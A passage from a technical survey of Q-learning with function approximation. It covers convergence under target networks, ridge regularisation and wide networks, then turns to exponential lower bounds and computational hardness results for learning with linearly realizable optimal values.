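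The limit may also depend on the initial weights. With rewards of −4 and 0, value iteration with truncation has stable solutions at θ = −0.625, which encodes the worst policy, and θ = 14, which encodes the optimal one. Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts at θ = 0 and goes to −0.625. A bound on the distance to Q* therefore does not guarantee a unique limit or, when E is large, a good policy.

### Regularisation

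Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combine a target network with ridge regularisation, which adds −αηθ to each update and so pulls the weights towards zero. The target network changes slowly and passes through two projections that keep its weights within large balls. If the features are small enough relative to η, the regression solution changes by less than the target weights do, so the procedure is a contraction. The weights then converge with probability 1 to the only solution, within the ball, of

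(A + ηI)θ = b,

where A and b depend on the current greedy and behaviour policies. The behaviour policy may change at every step, provided it keeps exploring and varies smoothly with the weights. It need not resemble the greedy policy.

Scaling the features down enough always satisfies the size condition, but the same η then has a stronger effect. The larger the radius of the ball, the smaller the features must be. For policy evaluation, Zhang and colleagues bound the distance from the regularised solution to the true values, but their theorem for Q-learning has no such bound.

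Chen and colleagues object that this method effectively solves a problem with a smaller discount factor and so misses Q* even with a table. The calculation is short. If every state-action pair has the same share d of the data, the regularised equation becomes

Q = c(r + γP max Q), with c = d/(d + η),

where P max Q is the expected maximal next value. Multiplying all the rewards by c does not affect the policy, but the discount factor falls from γ to cγ. In the A and B process, d is 0.25. With η = 0.25, the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and the greedy policy stays in A for a return of 10 instead of 18. Any η below 0.2 leaves the policy optimal. In larger problems d is smaller, and with 1,000 equally common pairs an η of only 0.001 halves the discount factor.

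The target network is unnecessary for convergence if η is large enough. In *Regularized Q-learning*, Lim, Kim and Lee (2022) proved that adding a suitable regularisation term makes Q-learning converge, and they bounded the error of the limit. Their proof required non-negative, orthogonal features. Lim and Lee were later able to remove this requirement because a large enough η always produces row dominance. With p features, each below 1/√p in absolute value, η > 3 is sufficient.

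Features this small have a length below 1, so no eigenvalue λ of Σ exceeds 1. The ridge term multiplies each component of an ordinary least-squares fit by λ/(λ + η), which is less than a quarter. An agent regularised this heavily gives very little weight to future rewards. A smaller η may be enough in practice, but it must still be large enough to offset any instability the data cause.

On Baird's star, Zhang and colleagues found that Q-learning with a target network converged even without regularisation, while ordinary Q-learning diverged even with a mild ridge term. They left open the question of when the ridge weight η can be zero. The two-state example from Chen and colleagues shows that a target network alone is not always enough.

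In the one-state example with rewards of 4 and 0 and γ = 0.9, setting η = 1 changes the average update for positive θ from 2 + 0.4θ to 2 − 0.6θ. The weight then converges to 3.3 instead of diverging, and the greedy policy is again the worse one.

### Very wide networks

An over-parameterised neural network has far more weights than it needs to fit its data. If such a network is wide enough and its weights stay close to their initial values, it behaves almost like a linear function whose features are the network's gradients at the start of training. Cai and colleagues (2019) and Xu and Gu (2020) used this approximation to analyse neural Q-learning. Chen and colleagues say that these analyses rely on an assumption like the one Melo and colleagues made for linear features, and they consider it impossible to satisfy unless γ is extremely small.

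Width solves the problem of representation, but not the problem with the incremental update. In the nearly linear regime, the average change in the estimates follows

dQ/dt = K D (T*Q − Q),

where D holds the data frequencies and each entry of K is the inner product of the gradients for two state-action pairs. If the network can fit any table of values, K is invertible and the update is zero only at Q*. When K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the network behaves like a table. But K can also have large entries off the diagonal. In the two-state example with the extra feature, K has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 5), and the estimates diverge.

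A target network with enough regression steps between copies would remove the effect of K and restore value iteration, as long as the network stayed in this regime. Another approach is to cancel K directly. Achiam and colleagues (2019), cited by Zhang and colleagues, studied the divergence of neural Q-learning through a similar linearisation and stabilised training in experiments by preconditioning the updates. These arguments no longer apply if a network's features change substantially during training, as they may in practice. Both target-network papers leave neural networks to future work.

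### Assumptions and guarantees

In the table, e is the largest error from compressing and reconstructing Q*, and the loss is the most that the greedy policy's return can fall below the optimal return from any state.

| Assumption | Algorithm | Limit | Policy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per cell; Q* varies by at most δ within a cell | Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy | unique, within δ/(1 − γ) of Q* | loss at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² |
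| Non-negative averaging in both directions | Wang's modified update | unique, within e/(1 − γ) of Q* | loss at most 2e/(1 − γ)² |
| Bellman completeness | fitted value iteration with exact fits | Q* | optimal after finitely many rounds |
| Bellman completeness | ordinary Q-learning | Q* if the weights converge, but they may diverge | optimal only if they converge |
| Enough exploration | target network with truncation | possibly several; expected error at most E/(1 − γ), plus terms that vanish | expected loss at most 2E/(1 − γ)², plus terms that vanish |
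| Small features and a smooth behaviour policy | target network with regularisation | unique within the ball, but biased | none |
| Large enough η and a fixed behaviour policy | regularised Q-learning | unique but biased | none in general |
| Very wide network and a strong condition on the data | neural Q-learning | close to a solution for the linearised network | none in general |

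## Limits on any algorithm when only the optimal values are representable

Mehta and Meyn's two-state process shows that realizability alone does not ensure that Q-learning finds Q*. The failure is due to the algorithm, because the process has only four state-action pairs and a tabular agent would learn the values of all of them.

When there are too many states for a table, the number of samples an algorithm needs should depend on the number of features d and the number of steps H in an episode, but not on the number of states. Theorists usually require it to grow no faster than a polynomial in d and H. A theorem from 2020 shows that no algorithm can guarantee this under realizability alone, that is, when the only assumption is that the optimal values are representable. Most results of this kind concern undiscounted episodes of fixed length.

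### Deterministic problems

Realizability is enough if both transitions and rewards are deterministic. Wen and Van Roy (2013) prove this in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* for an algorithm called optimistic constraint propagation. It keeps the set of all representable value functions consistent with its observations. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value assigned by any function in the set.

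The proof bounds the number of episodes with a suboptimal return. In any such episode, the agent must have taken at least one action whose value did not yet follow from the values it knew. The last such action leads to a state whose optimal value the agent already knows. Because nothing is random, the action's value is exactly the observed reward plus that known value. Each suboptimal episode therefore determines one more independent combination of weights. With d weights for each of the H steps, there can be at most dH suboptimal episodes. For 10 features and 20 steps, the limit is 200, regardless of the number of states.

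This algorithm is identical to Q-learning with a step size of 1 and infinite initial estimates when values are stored in a table, but the two differ when values are computed from features. Wen and Van Roy note that methods such as SARSA have no comparable guarantee, even when the features can represent Q*.

Temporal-difference control can also be slow with a table if the agent explores poorly. In another of their examples, the states form a row and the agent starts at the left end. With 20 states and 20 steps, it earns a reward only if it moves right 19 times in succession. If all estimates start at zero, an ε-greedy agent that breaks ties at random needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the reward. Tabular Q-learning still converges to the optimal policy, but very late. Starting the estimates at 1 would encourage the agent to try untested actions, and learning time would then grow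 only linearly with the number of states.

### Small errors in the features

The guarantee for deterministic problems fails if the features represent Q* only approximately. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses a binary tree in which the agent chooses between two branches at each level. One end state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. A tree with 30 levels has about 537 million end states, and an agent without useful features must try about half of them on average to find the reward.

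Du and colleagues give the states feature vectors of length 1 that are nearly orthogonal. The number of such vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension, so about 16,000 features are enough for 537 million vectors with pairwise inner products within 0.1 of zero. If the weights equal the rewarding state's vector, the estimate is 1 for that state and within 0.1 of zero for every other. This works equally well wherever the reward is, so an agent that finds no reward at one end state learns almost nothing about the rest. Representing every possible location exactly would require as many features as end states.

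The theorem assumes two actions and features that approximate the values of every policy, including Q*, to within δ. To find a policy within ½ of the optimal return with probability 0.9, any algorithm needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

min( |S|, 2ᴴ, exp(dδ²/16) ),

where |S| is the number of states. The bound holds even if the agent knows all the transitions in advance. Du and colleagues also prove a bound of order min(2ᴴ, 2ᵈ) for features that can express the optimal policy exactly but need not represent its values.

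### Exact features and random rewards

In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) remove the approximation error and give the algorithm a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any state-action pair it queries. Even so, an algorithm that guarantees a return within 9/128 (about 0.07) of the optimum needs exponentially many queries in either d or H. With a discount factor of at least 2/3, the number of queries is exponential in d.

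All transitions in the example are deterministic, and only some rewards at the last step are random. One hidden action is the best choice throughout. Taking it in the first state gives a large reward, but the number of actions is exponential in d, so an algorithm is unlikely to find it by guessing. The only other information about it comes from the last step, where the other actions earn a reward of 1 with tiny probabilities that depend on which action is hidden.

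The advantage of the hidden action is at least ¼ at the first step and shrinks by roughly a constant factor at each later step. If it halves each time and there are 20 steps, the random rewards at the last step appear at most about once in three million queries.

With a single step, the problem would be ordinary linear regression, which needs only polynomially many queries for any number of actions. Over several steps, regression errors can compound. In Weisz and colleagues' analysis of least-squares value iteration, the error bound grows by a factor of 2 + √(2d) per step, where d is the number of features. With 50 features, the bound grows 12-fold per step and about 249,000-fold over five steps.

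### A hidden action with a clear advantage

With a simulator, a constant gap between the best and second-best actions makes learning easier, because rough value estimates are enough to identify the best action. The algorithm first estimates the values at the last step to within half the gap, which makes its greedy choices there optimal. It can then follow those choices to collect unbiased samples of the optimal values one step earlier, so the errors do not compound.

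*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that the gap is not enough for efficient learning when the agent must begin every episode at the start. The paper's example has m actions, one state for each action, and a terminal state. Each action i has a unit vector vᵢ, and the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −1/6 and 1/6. This allows m to be as large as about e^(d/288), where d is the dimension of the vectors.

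One action, a*, is secretly the best. Suppose the agent is in state i and takes a different action j. Let p = vᵢ·vⱼ + ⅓, which lies between 1/6 and ½. Before the last step, the rules are:

- If j is a*, the agent earns p and moves to the terminal state.
- Otherwise it pays p/3. It moves to state j with probability p and to the terminal state with probability 1 − p.

(Taking action i in state i earns 1/8 and also leads to the terminal state.) From state j, the best choice is a*, which earns vⱼ·v* + ⅓, where v* is the vector of a*. The optimal value of taking any other action j in state i is therefore

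−p/3 + p(vⱼ·v* + ⅓) = p vⱼ·v*.

The same formula gives the correct value p for a*, so Q* is exactly linear, and the best action's value exceeds the second-best's by at least 1/24 in every state. The agent is given the feature vector pvⱼ but not the weights v*.

The agent can learn about a* only by taking it or by surviving to the last step, where the rewards reveal v*. With d = 5,760 and H = 30, there are about 485 million actions, and an episode survives to the last step with probability at most one in 537 million. For general d and H, finding a policy within 0.05 of the optimum with probability above 0.1 takes at least 2^(c·min(d,H)) samples, where c is a positive constant. A simulator would let the agent start at the last step and work out v* from about d rewards.

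### Fewer actions

These two constructions use exponentially many actions. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, prove that far fewer actions, the lesser of d^¼ and √H, are enough to force exponentially many queries, though the exponent is also smaller and is proportional to that number of actions. They also prove that polynomially many queries suffice if the number of actions is fixed and the transitions are deterministic. The table summarises what these results imply for exactly linear Q*.

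| Transitions | Rewards | Number of actions | Are polynomially many samples enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | deterministic | any | yes |
| deterministic | random | fixed | yes, with a simulator |
| deterministic | random | at least min(d^¼, √H) | no, even with a simulator |
| random | random | fixed | left open in 2021 |

Another 2021 result, by Simon Du and others, covers random transitions and any number of actions if the optimal state values V* are linear as well as Q*. Both must be linear in every state, including states that the agent can never reach. Weisz and colleagues show that the exponential bound applies again if this is required only in reachable states.

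### Few samples but too much computation

A problem may also require few samples but an impractical amount of computation. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) consider problems with linear V* and Q*, deterministic transitions, random rewards and two actions. Polynomially many samples are enough, but no randomised algorithm can reliably find a policy within ¼ of the optimum in polynomial time unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

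The proof turns a logic puzzle into a control problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables. A solution is an assignment of values to the variables that satisfies every clause, and the puzzle has at most one. A state is an assignment and a clause that it doesn't satisfy. The agent chooses which of the three variables in that clause to flip. If there is a solution, it satisfies the clause, so it must differ from the current assignment in at least one of those three variables. Some action therefore always leads closer to the solution.

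Reaching the solution earns a large reward. Running out of time earns a reward so rarely that a fast algorithm will almost certainly never see one, but these rare rewards are needed to make the optimal values linear. A fast algorithm for the control problem would therefore also solve the puzzle. (A small change reduces the three actions to two.)

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the bound to exponential time in d and H, under a stronger assumption about how hard such puzzles are. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) shows that the problem remains hard even if the features can represent the values of every policy in a class, such as the softmax policies.

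Bellman completeness makes fast computation possible in more cases. Value iteration works if the data are varied enough, but the agent must first collect such data. Earlier methods needed few samples to do this but had to solve nonconvex optimisation problems. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of actions. The algorithm adds bonuses to the rewards to encourage exploration. Standard bonuses would create targets that the features cannot represent, so it uses bonuses that keep the targets linear. To come within ε of the optimum with A actions, it needs (HdA/ε)^O(A) samples and steps of computation, which quickly becomes impractical as A grows.

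*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) removes this dependence on the number of actions when transitions are deterministic but rewards and initial states are random. Its algorithm looks for a small set of policies whose features cover every direction that other policies can reach, and uses those policies to estimate the rewards. The algorithm needs only a way to find the highest-valued action in a given state. The general case, with random transitions and many actions, is still open.

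*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions when the features can represent the values of every policy. It also surveys algorithms that assume linearity only for Q* and reports that all of them need further conditions. Some require a fully deterministic process. Others require a minimum gap in value between actions, plus either a simulator or both deterministic transitions and a fixed initial state.

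An agent that learns from a fixed data set is also limited because it cannot collect the data it lacks. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs problems with only four candidate value functions, in which realizability and Bellman completeness both hold and the data cover the optimal policy's choices. The number of samples needed to reach a fixed accuracy still grows without limit as the gap between the actions' values shrinks.

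### Slow convergence remains possible

The lower bounds mean that for every algorithm, some problem in a large family requires many samples. An algorithm can still eventually find the optimal policy in a fixed finite problem, as tabular Q-learning does if it keeps exploring. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent could try each of the m actions until it found a*. The number of attempts would be exponential in d, but smaller than the number of entries in a Q-learning table.

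An algorithm can also eventually find the optimal policy without a table, by drawing weight vectors at random, measuring the return of each one's greedy policy over more and more episodes, and keeping the best. This works if the features can represent Q* and every state has a single best action, because all weights close enough to the correct ones then encode the optimal policy. Some draw will eventually be that close, though this may take exponentially long.

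Realizability alone does not guarantee that temporal-difference control converges, even eventually. A convergence theorem must therefore apply to a modified update or make further assumptions about the features or the data.

Proving that a method also needs only polynomially many samples requires further assumptions, such as Bellman completeness or fully deterministic dynamics. It also requires a way to handle exploration, since an ε-greedy agent can need exponentially many episodes even with a table. Without such assumptions, any bound on the number of samples must grow with the number of states or exponentially with d or H. This holds even if a nearly optimal policy is enough, because the lower bounds already allow a loss of 0.05 or more.
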